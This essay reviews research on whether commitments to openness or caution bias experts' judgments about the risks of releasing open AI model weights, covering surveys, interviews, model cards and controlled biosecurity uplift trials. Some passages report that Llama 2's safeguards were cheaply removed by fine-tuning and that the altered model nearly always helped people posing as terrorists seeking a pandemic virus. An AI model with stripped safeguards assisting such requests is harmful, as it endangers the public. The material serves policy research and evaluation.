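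In 1991, Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues tested the effect of ideology directly, apparently on the same scientists, in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government nuclear laboratory, paid for the work. Participants placed themselves on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. Liberal state legislators saw more risk in nuclear waste than conservatives did, but ideology made no significant difference among scientists after the researchers allowed for other beliefs.

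One of those other beliefs was that pollution and other man-made problems had brought the world to the brink of disaster. Suppose liberal politics makes a scientist more likely to believe this, and the belief makes nuclear waste seem more dangerous to her. Her politics would have affected her risk judgment, but the whole effect would appear in the statistics as an effect of her belief about disaster. The result therefore counts against a direct effect of ideology on scientists' risk judgments, but not against an indirect one.

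Jenkins-Smith and colleagues also measured something close to asymmetric scrutiny. They asked people how likely they would be to change their minds if a neutral source reported that nuclear waste was more dangerous than they had thought, or less dangerous. On a four-point scale, scientists averaged 2.98 for the bad news and 2.82 for the good news, a gap of 0.16. The gap was 0.41 among the general public and 0.54 among members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues used the term "risk ratchet" for this greater readiness to raise a risk estimate than to lower it.

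Scientists came closest to treating good and bad news alike. But the gap was only 0.18 among members of business associations, so scientific training may not be the reason. The question was also hypothetical, and people may not know how they would react.

One scientist explained in the margin that he deliberately favoured the bad news, because overestimating a risk does less harm than underestimating it. That reasoning justifies precautions but not a higher estimate. If he reports the higher figure as his estimate and a government then adds its own safety margin, the government will count the same caution twice.

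### Identity-protective cognition

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, theorizes that values can change people's beliefs about facts. He proposes that people accept or dismiss evidence in ways that protect their standing in a group they belong to, which he calls identity-protective cognition. One person's opinion about nuclear waste has almost no effect on how a country stores it, but her friends could lose respect for her if she disagrees with them. She may therefore gain more from agreeing with them than from being right, and this can influence her without her noticing.

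Kahan and his colleagues tested the theory in an experiment with 1,850 members of the public, most of whom knew little about nanotechnology. Some read balanced information about its possible risks and benefits, and others read none. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, reports that those who read the information polarised according to their cultural attitudes to technological risk in general.

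The experiment also offered a new explanation for an old poll result, that people who knew more about nanotechnology were more likely to think it safe. People who already liked technology were much more likely to have read about nanotechnology. Many commentators had instead concluded from the poll result that learning about nanotechnology would reassure the public. Similarly, if people who know open models well consider them safe, that might be because of what they know, or because people who already like open models are more likely to learn about them.

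### When polarisation is rational

The psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020 that common experiments on politically motivated reasoning can't distinguish it from ordinary reasoning by people who start with different beliefs. The nanotechnology experiment has the same problem. Someone who thinks companies usually hide the dangers of their products has reason to find a description of risks more believable than one of benefits, even if she doesn't care what her friends think.

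Prior beliefs can make it rational to distrust a study because of its result. Suppose two toxicologists read a laboratory's report that a chemical is safe. Before reading it, one thought there was a 90 per cent chance that the chemical was dangerous, and the other thought there was a 10 per cent chance. Both thought the laboratory was equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and that a competent laboratory's report would be right while an incompetent one's would be no better than a coin toss.

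| | Worried toxicologist | Unworried toxicologist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the chemical is dangerous, before the report | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that it is dangerous, after the report | 75% | 4% |
| Chance that the laboratory is competent, before the report | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that it is competent, after the report | 17% | 64% |

The worried toxicologist now thinks the laboratory is probably incompetent, and the unworried one thinks it is probably competent. Both have followed the rules of probability, though an outsider might accuse them of judging the laboratory by whether they liked its answer. The worried toxicologist would be making a mistake only if she distrusted the laboratory and also kept her estimate at 90 per cent.

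This makes asymmetric scrutiny harder to use as a test for bias. To show that a researcher is biased, we need to know not only that she finds more faults in unwelcome studies, but also what she believed beforehand and whether she had good reasons for it. Even if she responds rationally to her prior belief, the belief itself may not be rational. If the worried toxicologist arrived at 90 per cent because all her friends thought so, her values still influenced her judgment, but at an earlier stage.

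Kahan's best-known result suggests that skill with numbers increases political polarisation, which would be bad news for experts if it were reliable. He and his colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a table of figures to interpret. For some people the figures were about whether a cream cured a rash, and for others whether a gun ban reduced crime. People who were good with numbers did better on the cream version. On the gun ban version, they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics.

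Later work has not supported the claim that skill makes this bias worse. In 2021 Tappin, Pennycook and Rand published three studies that accounted for people's prior beliefs. Political identity still affected how people reasoned, which supports part of Kahan's theory, but they found no evidence that the effect was stronger in more sophisticated thinkers. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand tested a large probability sample of Americans and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning, so skill may not protect people from this bias either.

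### Judges in and outside their own field

Kahan and his colleagues tested professional training separately from general cleverness in a 2016 study. They gave invented legal problems to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. One problem was whether people who left water containers in a wildlife preserve had broken a law against littering. In one version they were helping immigrants who had entered the country illegally, and in the other they were building a fence to keep such immigrants out.

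The public's answers depended on their cultural values, as did the law students' to a slightly smaller extent, but the judges' and lawyers' answers didn't. However, the judges were as divided as the public tends to be on climate change and legalising marijuana. Legal training and experience seem to have kept their values from affecting their judgment only when they were reasoning about law.

The toxicologists were less protected from the influence of their values than the judges were, even though they were working in their own field. Perhaps the judges did better because judges share rules for interpreting a law, and higher courts correct their mistakes. The toxicologists disagreed about whether animal tests predict cancer in people, and nobody could quickly show which of them was right. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* similarly argues that values influence scientists most when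 they work at the limits of their expertise. The judges might have been less impartial in real cases, where the outcome matters more to them.

### What carries over to AI

These studies give us reason to expect AI experts' risk judgments to vary with their employers and specialties. Beaudrie and colleagues recommended consulting experts at every stage of a technology's life, from development to regulation. For open models, that would mean asking people who investigate fraud and cyberattacks as well as people who build models. It would also help to ask experts for their estimate of harm separately from their opinion about release, because the nanoscientists' support for regulation partly reflected their economic views.

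The effect sizes from these surveys don't apply to machine learning, because none of the surveys measured anything like the openness norm. Economic conservatism is not a good substitute, since people on the left and the right support open models for different reasons, and neither is enthusiasm for technology, since someone can be enthusiastic about AI and still want to keep model weights private. Employers may also influence judgments in a different direction. A chemical company gains if people think its products are safe, whereas a company that sells a closed model may gain if people think open models are dangerous.

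Given the study of judges, it matters what an AI researcher is an expert in. A machine learning researcher may be as good at judging what a model can do as a judge is at interpreting a law. But some parts of a risk estimate cannot be learned by testing the model, such as how often criminals succeed without it. On those, she may be no better protected from the influence of her values than a judge is when assessing the risks of climate change.

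An experiment could test this better than the surveys in other fields did. Researchers could first ask AI scientists how much openness matters to them and how dangerous they expect a particular model to be. Then they could describe the same trial of the model to everyone, but tell half of them that the model helped novices carry out an attack and the other half that it didn't. If the scientists who cared most about openness found more faults in the version where the model helped than did colleagues who cared less about openness but had expected the same level of danger, that would be good evidence that their values had affected their judgment.

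## What studies of AI researchers and developers have found

Some studies of people who build AI asked directly about sharing, or followed communities that share on principle, so their results are more relevant to openness than surveys of toxicologists and nanoscientists are.

### A deepfake project whose leaders oppose its misuse

A deepfake is a video in which software has replaced one person's likeness with another's. According to a 2019 count, 96 per cent of deepfakes online were pornography made without the subject's consent, so people who write this software can hardly avoid thinking about misuse. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed eleven members of a project that makes a free deepfake program. Some wrote the code, some helped users or moderated discussions, and some made deepfakes as a hobby or a job.

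The project's leaders had publicly condemned non-consensual pornography. They banned anyone who discussed pornographic content in the project's chat and refused technical help to people who wanted to make it. But they thought they could do little else, mainly because the project's licence, the GPL, protects Freedom 0. One leader, who had helped choose the licence, said they couldn't keep anyone from using the software. Changing the licence would require the consent of many anonymous contributors, and a moderator thought that giving up open source would "kill the project".

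The leaders had discussed adding a filter to block pornographic images. Many members saw no point, because anyone could delete the filter from the code. One leader feared it would do harm, since users might move to a fork (a copy that other people develop separately) where nobody enforced any ethical rules. Another member pointed out that people who want to make pornographic videos mostly don't care how the software works, so a filter would stop many of them, though not the good programmers. Choosing between these views requires estimating how many users the filter would deter and how many would leave for a fork, but the members gave no numbers for either.

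Several project members argued that someone else would supply the software if they didn't. One leader made this argument about a likely attempt to use the project's software to influence an election. Others compared the software to paint or Photoshop and put the responsibility on the user.

Most of these arguments don't deny the harm. One member said face-swapping could hurt people more than Photoshop could, but still wanted to leave its use to each person's conscience. In this project, the commitment to openness seems to have affected which remedies people considered more than how much harm they expected.

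Some members argued that the danger was small. Some said that convincing deepfakes took too much skill and expensive hardware for most troublemakers, though the leaders were trying to make the program more realistic and easier to use. Others said that spreading deepfakes widely would protect the public by teaching people to distrust videos. These arguments fit together poorly, because the first depends on good deepfakes staying rare and the second on deepfakes becoming common. Since different people made them, nobody necessarily contradicted himself, but the members as a group had a reassuring answer whichever way the technology developed.

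One leader sometimes learned from crash reports that a user was making pornography. He tried not to read those details, because he needed the reports to fix bugs and believed he couldn't stop the user anyway. This was the closest anyone in the interviews came to avoiding evidence of misuse, and he opposed that misuse. But he already knew it happened, so reading more reports might not have changed his estimate much.

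The leaders also had practical reasons to be careful. Google had removed the project from its search results, and GitHub had put its page behind a login. One leader said the public statement against misuse was a response to such measures. We therefore can't tell from the interviews how careful the leaders would have been without this pressure.

Widder and colleagues chose the project because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics. Its leaders complained that a competing project linked directly to a pornographic website, and interviews at that project might have gone very differently. Eleven men's accounts of their own motives can show how people reason about openness and harm, but not how common that reasoning is.

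### Why a forum for local models distrusts "safety"

In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger group, the users of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, where people discuss running open models on their own computers. They collected 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort them by topic, and selected the most-discussed posts on the relevant topics. One researcher then coded the themes in 134 posts and 2,270 comments. The findings about risk and regulation come from 55 of those posts.

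The members in this sample wanted to be free to fine-tune models however they liked, and they saw little risk in misuse. They reasoned that bad actors will always exist, whether or not models are available. That's true, but it doesn't tell us how much risk available models add. Safety researchers treat removing a model's refusals as a danger, but members saw it as a benefit. One member compared a filtered model to "a dull knife that can't cut".

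They made a more specific prediction about bans: if trusted sites such as Hugging Face couldn't host open models, people would get them from a black market, where files might be unsafe. Someone could investigate this claim about harm, for example by checking how often unofficial copies contain malicious code.

Critics on the forum described "safety" as a cover for regulatory capture, in which companies get rules written to protect themselves from competitors. They objected to SB 1047, a California bill with a "kill switch" requirement they thought open models couldn't meet. Their suspicion has some basis, but people who assume that every warning is lobbying can dismiss test results without reading them.

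Members were more relaxed about the motives of companies that release models. They knew Meta had commercial reasons for giving away Llama and didn't mind, as long as the community benefited too. Many earned money from open models themselves, for instance by fine-tuning them for businesses. They seem to have applied a double standard, since they held commercial motives against people who issued warnings but not against people who released weights. They could reply that a downloaded model works whatever Meta's motives were, whereas accepting a warning often means trusting whoever gives it. That's a good reason to check warnings carefully, but not to reject them without checking.

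Lee and colleagues didn't measure what share of members held each view. They chose the posts with the most comments, which probably favoured topics that people argue about. At least half of the commenters in the sampled threads commented only once, so a few regulars could also have shaped the discussion. The posts end ten days after DeepSeek released R1, and members who saw little risk in the open models of 2024 may have thought differently about later ones such as GLM-5.3.

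### What researchers think they should share

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed mainstream AI researchers rather than people who, like those on r/LocalLLaMA, had chosen to spend their free time on open models. In September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, they emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 answered at least part of the survey.

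Fifty-nine per cent agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, including 20 per cent who agreed strongly. The question defined this as a strong norm or policy of having serious, informed discussions about the ethics of publishing. Agreeing doesn't commit anyone to withholding a paper, and the discussions could cover privacy or unfairness as well as misuse. Still, most of these researchers saw a need for discussion before publication, even with a habit of sharing.

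Zhang and colleagues also asked how openly researchers should share different parts of their work. The strictest answer was that researchers must share that part every time. The next strictest, which is close to the openness norm, was that they need a very strong reason not to. Among respondents, 84 per cent chose the strictest answer for a high-level description of the methods, but only 22 per cent chose it for the trained model.

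Many of the respondents outside the 22 per cent may still have wanted researchers to release models in most cases. On average, respondents thought researchers should be encouraged, but not required, to share code, data and models. Even in 2019, then, the norm was much more flexible for models than for the ideas behind them.

Researchers in academia and industry didn't differ significantly in their answers about sharing. Toxicologists' views did vary by employer in the surveys of them, but they were judging danger, while these researchers were giving opinions about sharing. The survey could also have missed a moderate difference, because each person rated only three of seven parts of research, chosen at random, so at most about 225 people rated any one part. Zhang and colleagues add that their sample may underrepresent people who work on companies' products, because they are less likely to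 publish at these conferences.

Five years later, in the summer of 2024, most respondents to another survey agreed that advanced AI models should be open source. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report the answers of 4,260 researchers who had posted AI papers on arXiv. The team deliberately left "open source" undefined, so some respondents may have been thinking of downloadable weights and others of published training data. The result shows that the phrase was popular with researchers, but not how much danger they would accept for the sake of openness.

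### What researchers and developers list as dangers

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They received 3,718 written answers and sorted them into about fifty categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6 per cent. Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use, was second at 9.9 per cent, followed by misinformation at 8.8 and the effect on jobs at 7.1. The concentration of power, a worry often cited as a reason for open models, was at 3.9 per cent.

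Malicious use was the worry researchers named most often, but only about one in ten named it. The categories also overlap. One answer under "misuse" was about a powerful tool in the wrong hands, which sounds malicious, and one under "malicious use" cited armed forces and greedy corporations as well as criminals. A researcher's greatest worry also may not be the harm they consider most likely. The survey therefore shows that AI researchers are aware of malicious use, but not how likely they think it is or whether they connect it with open weights.

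Eighty-seven per cent of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 per cent in a survey of the British public. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much, which resembles the pattern among toxicologists. But two-thirds of the researchers agreed that people who create AI systems should answer for the systems' effects on the world, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the user is responsible.

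Developers rarely mention malicious use when they describe their own models. Hugging Face encourages them to publish a model card, a short document about what a model does and where it fails. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected all 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section related to risk, and about 85 per cent of those sections had no real content, nearly always because the developer had not filled in that part of the template. The remaining 9,668 cards, about 2 per cent of the total, had substantive information about risk.

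Malicious use accounted for 4 per cent of the risks that developers did mention, compared with 44 per cent for bias and toxic output and 37 per cent for technical failures. In the AI Incident Database, a collection of news reports about harm from AI, malicious use made up 22 per cent of cases. Rao and colleagues concluded from this comparison that developers have a blind spot.

They may well have one, but the comparison exaggerates it. Journalists are more likely to report a deepfake fraud than a program that misreads long documents. The database also covers closed systems and others that aren't on Hugging Face, while many models on the site would be useless to a criminal. Developers often copy an earlier card when they adapt a model, and Rao and colleagues counted the copies, so the choices of a few authors strongly affect the results.

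A developer who leaves the risk section empty may be uploading a class project or may not know what to write, so an empty section doesn't mean that she considers the model safe. In a study of the site's cards from 2022, under a tenth of the risk sections were empty. The template may explain much of the change since then, because a developer who ignores it now leaves a blank section, whereas she might once have left no section at all.

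Rao and colleagues had no comparison group of developers who keep their models private, so we also can't attribute the blanks to a commitment to openness. The cards do show that most people who publish models do so without writing down any assessment of misuse. If the norm is to share unless there is a strong reason not to, a developer who never looks for such a reason will always be free to publish.

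### Political views and the neutrality of discoveries

In the dissertation *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) tested whether scientists' values are related to the risks they see in AI. A total of 2,352 scientists at American institutions who had published on AI completed a survey in March and April 2022, and Bao analysed 2,199 of the responses. Respondents rated how likely AI was to do various kinds of good and harm, and placed themselves on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative, once for social issues and once for economic issues.

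More conservative scientists saw less risk and more benefit, even after Bao controlled for age, gender, field and several other factors. The effect on perceived risk was small. Scientists who gave the most conservative answer on both political scales would rate the risk about three-quarters of a point lower, on a seven-point scale, than those who gave the most liberal answers. Political views and attitudes to scientific authority together explained 4.6 per cent of the variation in perceived risk. Scientists who paid more attention to political news saw more risk, and this link was stronger than that between either political scale and perceived risk.

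The harms in Bao's study were greater inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberties and the loss of jobs. None was misuse in the sense of a criminal using a model. Liberals and conservatives already disagree about inequality and power, so we'd most expect politics to matter on these subjects. Bao's result is evidence that AI scientists' values are correlated with their forecasts, but it can't be extended to cyberattacks or biological weapons.

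Bao's survey also asked scientists whether a discovery is neither good nor bad in itself, so that only its use matters, a question closer to the arguments for openness. If people adopt this view to avoid thinking about harm, those who hold it should see less risk. Bao grouped the scientists by how they rated AI's risks and benefits, and the three largest groups answered as follows.

| Group | Share of scientists | Average agreement that discoveries are neutral (1 to 5) |
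|---|---|---|
| Supportive: high benefit, low risk | 23% | 3.85 |
| Ambivalent: high benefit, high risk | 41% | 3.76 |
| Sceptical: low benefit, high risk | 21% | 3.37 |

The ambivalent scientists saw about as much risk as the sceptical ones, but they agreed that discoveries are neutral nearly as much as the supportive ones did. Belief in neutrality seems to be linked more to seeing large benefits than to seeing little danger. Many scientists evidently believe both that AI is dangerous and that users are responsible, like the deepfake developer who left everything to the user's conscience.

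The exact sizes of the groups are less reliable, because they depend on the statistical method used to sort people. A 2025 article by Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard evidently uses the same survey but a different method. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary of the article, 40.9 per cent of the scientists were ambivalent, almost the same as before, but only 9.5 per cent were sceptical, less than half the earlier share.

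### Why these studies don't establish bias

To find out whether a commitment to openness distorts risk estimates, a researcher has to measure both in the same people and know what evidence they had.

| Study | Measure of attachment to openness | Measure of perceived danger |
|---|---|---|
| Widder and colleagues | Views given in interviews | Views given in interviews |
| Lee and colleagues | Views in forum posts | Views in forum posts |
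| Zhang and colleagues | What researchers should share | Importance of managing various problems |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Whether advanced models should be open source | Greatest single worry about AI |
| Bao | None | Likelihood of four social harms |
| Rao and colleagues | None | Risks that developers listed |

None of these six studies gave people the same evidence about a model and measured whether those more committed to openness judged it differently. In the interviews and forum posts, people used their commitments as reasons and ruled out options because of them. This can lead to bad decisions even when people estimate the harm accurately, so it is different from a distorted estimate.

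O'Donovan and colleagues asked the same people about open source and about their worries, but their paper doesn't compare the two sets of answers. As a first step, they could do that without another survey. If supporters of open source named malicious use less often than other researchers in the same field, that would at least show that the two attitudes are correlated.

Self-selection could produce such a link. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 programmers see little danger in open models and 700 see some. Half of the first group joins a forum for people who run such models, but only a tenth of the second group does. Of the forum's 220 members, 150 (68 per cent) see little danger, compared with 30 per cent of all the programmers, although joining changed nobody's mind.

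Self-selection also affects who answers a survey. The response rate was 7.6 per cent for O'Donovan and colleagues, 8 per cent for Bao and 17 per cent for Zhang and colleagues. If researchers who worry most about malicious use were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, a true figure of about 6 per cent would have appeared as 10.6 per cent. Nobody knows whether they were, and they could just as plausibly have been less likely to respond.

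Reverse causation is harder to rule out. A researcher may reasonably support open models because she has examined the evidence and concluded that they're fairly safe, in which case her estimate of the risk caused her commitment to openness. Zhang and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI safety research were more likely to support pre-publication review. Learning about the subject may have persuaded them, but people who were already worried may also have been more likely to study it. A third factor could also produce both support for openness and a low estimate of the risk. For example, years of work in computer security might make someone fond of open code and also give her good evidence that publishing flaws helps defenders.

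Surveying the same people over time would help show whether a company's release policy affects how its employees judge risk. Suppose someone had asked Meta's AI staff how dangerous the older Llama 3.1 was, once before the company launched Muse Spark as a closed model and again afterwards. If the same employees rated Llama 3.1 as more dangerous the second time, though the model hadn't changed, and employees of a company with a constant release policy didn't, Meta's change of policy would be a likely cause. New evidence about Llama 3.1 should have affected both groups.

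### An experiment that could settle the matter

A randomised experiment that shows AI researchers the same trial with opposite results could provide stronger evidence. The experimenter would first measure each researcher's commitment to openness without asking about danger. This rules out questions like "Do open models do more good than harm?", which require the researcher to estimate risk. Better questions would be how much salary the researcher would give up for the right to publish, or whether they would be ashamed to tell colleagues that they had withheld a model. The experimenter should ask these questions some weeks before the rest of the experiment, so that participants don't guess its purpose.

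The participants then read about a trial that compares novices using a new model whose safeguards have been removed to novices using a search engine. Before learning the result, each participant estimates the chance that the model helps novices, the chance that the trial will detect an effect if there is one, and the chance that it will show one by mistake if there isn't.

These answers determine how far her estimate should move. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the model helps, and that the trial would find an effect 80 per cent of the time if it does and 20 per cent of the time if it doesn't. A positive result should then raise her estimate to 63 per cent, and a negative one should lower it to 10 per cent.

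The experimenter now tells a random half of the participants that the model helped and the other half that it didn't, then asks everyone for a new estimate. In the table, a participant who discounts a result treats it as half as strong as she had said it would be, so it doubles or halves her odds instead of multiplying or dividing them by four.

| How people treat the evidence | Estimate if the model helped | Estimate if it didn't |
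|---|---|---|
| They follow their own figures | 63% | 10% |
| They discount only the alarming result | 46% | 10% |
| They discount only the reassuring result | 63% | 18% |
| They discount both results | 46% | 18% |

People who discount both results are slow to change their minds but don't favour either side. Bias towards openness would look like the second row, and bias towards caution like the third.

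Asking for the figures in advance also accounts for reasonable distrust, because each participant has already said how much she trusts the trial. She may still think less of the laboratory after seeing the result, but her estimate should change by the amount her earlier answers imply.

The experimenter still can't assign people a commitment to openness, so the committed researchers may differ from the others in some other way, such as being worse at probability. But she can vary whether openness is at stake. She could tell half of the participants that the developer will publish the model's weights if the trial finds no effect, and the other half that the developer has retired the model and won't release it whatever the trial finds. In both versions, the same independent laboratory has already finished the trial, so nobody has a new reason to doubt it.

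The developer's plans don't affect whether the model helped the novices. If researchers committed to openness give lower estimates of that help when a release depends on the answer, and less committed researchers don't, the best explanation is that the committed researchers want the release. Self-selection and reverse causation can't easily explain the difference, because participants were randomly assigned the version they read. Researchers committed to caution could take the same test, and if they were biased, they would give higher estimates when a release was at stake.

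The experiment would need about 3,100 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift that is five percentage points larger among committed researchers than among others, assuming that participants' estimates typically differ from the average by about 25 points. Detecting a ten-point difference would take about 800 participants. At a response rate of 8 per cent, recruiting 3,100 people would take about 39,000 invitations, which is possible, since O'Donovan and colleagues sent more than 99,000. Bao's dissertation also includes a randomised experiment in which AI scientists read different introductions to a special issue about working with social scientists, then rated how likely they were to use social science in their own work.

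Some participants might report a low estimate to support their side without believing it. To discourage this, the experimenter could use real trials whose results aren't public yet, ask participants to predict them, and pay for accuracy. If the gap between committed researchers and the others disappeared with payment, the groups probably differed in what they were willing to say rather than in what they believed.

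A researcher could also tell a random half of the participants that their colleagues will see their answers. Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition predicts more bias when the group is watching. An experiment with only private answers might find little bias among members of an open source project but miss any bias that appears when they discuss a release in front of one another.

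## Commitments and interests on the cautious side

Nobody has run such an experiment on people who favour restricting release either, but the dispute over whether open models would help people make biological weapons offers some evidence about them. Cautious researchers made strong claims in 2023, critics attacked their methods, and other researchers later ran controlled trials.

### A study with no search-engine group

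Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, tested two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with Meta's safeguards and one from developers who had removed them through training. Seventeen people in the Boston area, some of whom knew little biology, spent one to three hours asking both versions how to obtain a virus that had caused a past pandemic. They posed as terrorists and made their intentions obvious.

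Meta's version of Llama 2 almost always refused to help, while the altered version nearly always tried to. None of the participants learned enough to obtain the virus, though one came close. Gopal and colleagues still concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire such viruses, however good the safeguards. Removing Llama 2's safeguards had cost about $200, compared with roughly $5 million to train the model.

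The study gave good evidence that anyone can cheaply remove an open model's safeguards. But it had no group limited to internet search, so it couldn't show how much the model added to what people could find that way. Kapoor and colleagues criticised it for this omission.

Gopal and colleagues also checked failures more carefully than successes. When participants missed a key piece of information, the researchers questioned the altered model themselves and got it every time. That is a fair test of what the model could provide, but the researchers already knew what to ask. They didn't check whether participants could have used a search engine to find the answers they did get.

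The researchers had commitments on both sides. They described themselves as makers of open-source software who "profoundly regret these findings". Several worked for SecureBio, a non-profit that tries to prevent pandemics, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that supports much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI, funded the study. They wanted developers who release weights to carry insurance and be liable for catastrophes above a set size, but they didn't propose a ban.

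### 1a3orn's audit

Within weeks, the blogger 1a3orn published *Propaganda or Science* (2023), which followed every citation about biological risk in the policy paper by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues. 1a3orn thought that a case against open models needed evidence both that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere and that a lack of such information is what stops them from making weapons.

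According to 1a3orn, none of the cited work provided good evidence of either. The best of it was a set of statements by Anthropic, which hadn't published the data behind them. Much of the rest depended on one classroom exercise in which students without advanced scientific training asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The exercise also had no comparison group, but several other policy papers cited it.

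1a3orn also found that Open Philanthropy had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the exercise's authors worked, and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which published the policy paper. 1a3orn suggested that the funder might have paid for honest studies that happened to lack control groups, that it might have wanted something scientific enough to cite in a footnote, or that the truth could be somewhere in between.

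One of Gopal's coauthors replied that a search-engine group would have made the study more rigorous, but that the team had discussed including one and decided against it. The coauthor agreed that the study didn't show that the open models of 2023 significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but stood by the warning about later models. The coauthor also argued that a model is useful because it acts as a cheap tutor, and that anyone who expects it not to help with weapons should also be willing to bet that it won't help with drug research.

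1a3orn answered that most questions a novice would ask in a laboratory sound innocent, so a closed model would answer them too. This is a good point about marginal risk, because if a terrorist can get most of the tutoring from a closed model by leaving out the reason for asking, an open model adds only the help that the closed model would refuse.

Other readers pointed out that Seger and colleagues had stated in a footnote that they weren't claiming existing models were already too risky. 1a3orn accepted that the audit should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models. 1a3orn had also been less strict with reassuring evidence, since the audit's claim that most of the alarming information was easy to find was based on "a handful of Google searches", with no control group.

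A SecureBio employee offered another defence, saying that biosecurity researchers often have evidence they think is too dangerous to publish. The employee admitted that someone who misreads a secret example is still wrong. 1a3orn thought that organisations asking for laws based on secret evidence should pay people who disagree with them to work on joint studies. Withholding such evidence may be responsible, but it prevents outsiders from checking for bias.

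### What the controlled trials found

RAND's early trial had only 15 teams and used models from the summer of 2023. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial that the non-profit Active Site ran two years later. Active Site randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that block dangerous questions. Both groups spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, working on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus.

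Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out that AI had doubled the success rate. People with AI got further through the intermediate steps, and when Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.7 to 2.6 times, so even that modest benefit is uncertain.

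*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. For such tasks, the claim that people could do just as well with a search engine is no longer convincing. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that models may help considerably more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

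In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether an unreleased Amazon model helped non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The 527 participants wrote plans for invented scenarios. Some had only the internet, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used AI.

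Gupta and colleagues counted the model's help as material only if, for both new and revised plans, it was statistically significant and raised a score by at least a tenth of the scale. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the model raised the least concern in biology. Requiring the effect in both kinds of plan makes false alarms rare, but it can miss a model that helps with only one. Amazon retrained the model and reported that it then passed.

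We learn little from these trials about people who already have training. When Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates access to Claude Mythos Preview, they averaged 0.64 on a planning task, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though even the best plans weren't fully workable. After the Active Site trial, some people worried about biological risk argued that help for experts matters more than help for novices. They may have changed the standard, since the 2023 warnings were largely about amateurs. But the idea predates the trial, as Shevlane and Dafoe had argued in 2020 that publication matters most to people with some skill.

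### How cautious researchers responded to the Active Site trial

SecureBio and RAND went back to the trial's records to find out why AI had helped so little. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked at a task in which participants had to choose materials before starting the hands-on work. The trial had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method. Since 12 people finished the task, the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than 21, and a lack of manual skill may have stopped fewer people than the original count suggested.

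The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes. SecureBio has warned about this danger for years, so it had a reason to look for flaws in a reassuring result. But its explanation, that the models were out of date, can be tested by repeating the trial with newer ones. If the newer models help no more than the old ones did, and cautious researchers again say the models were out of date, the suspicion of bias will be much stronger.

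In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) what share of each study group would complete the core tasks. The forecasters answered before they saw the result.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
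| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. Most forecasters expected too much of AI, as they would if fear had inflated their estimates. But the virologists' largest error was in predicting that nearly a third of novices would succeed without AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Their median predictions with and without AI were only 10 percentage points apart, close to the superforecasters' gap of 8. Given the groups' sizes, the differences between them were also too small to be statistically significant.

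Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after learning the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the chance of a large outbreak caused by people in 2028, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. People whose fears didn't respond to evidence wouldn't have changed their estimates. However, Parry and colleagues didn't choose their forecasters for being committed to caution, and a small change may have been right for most of them.

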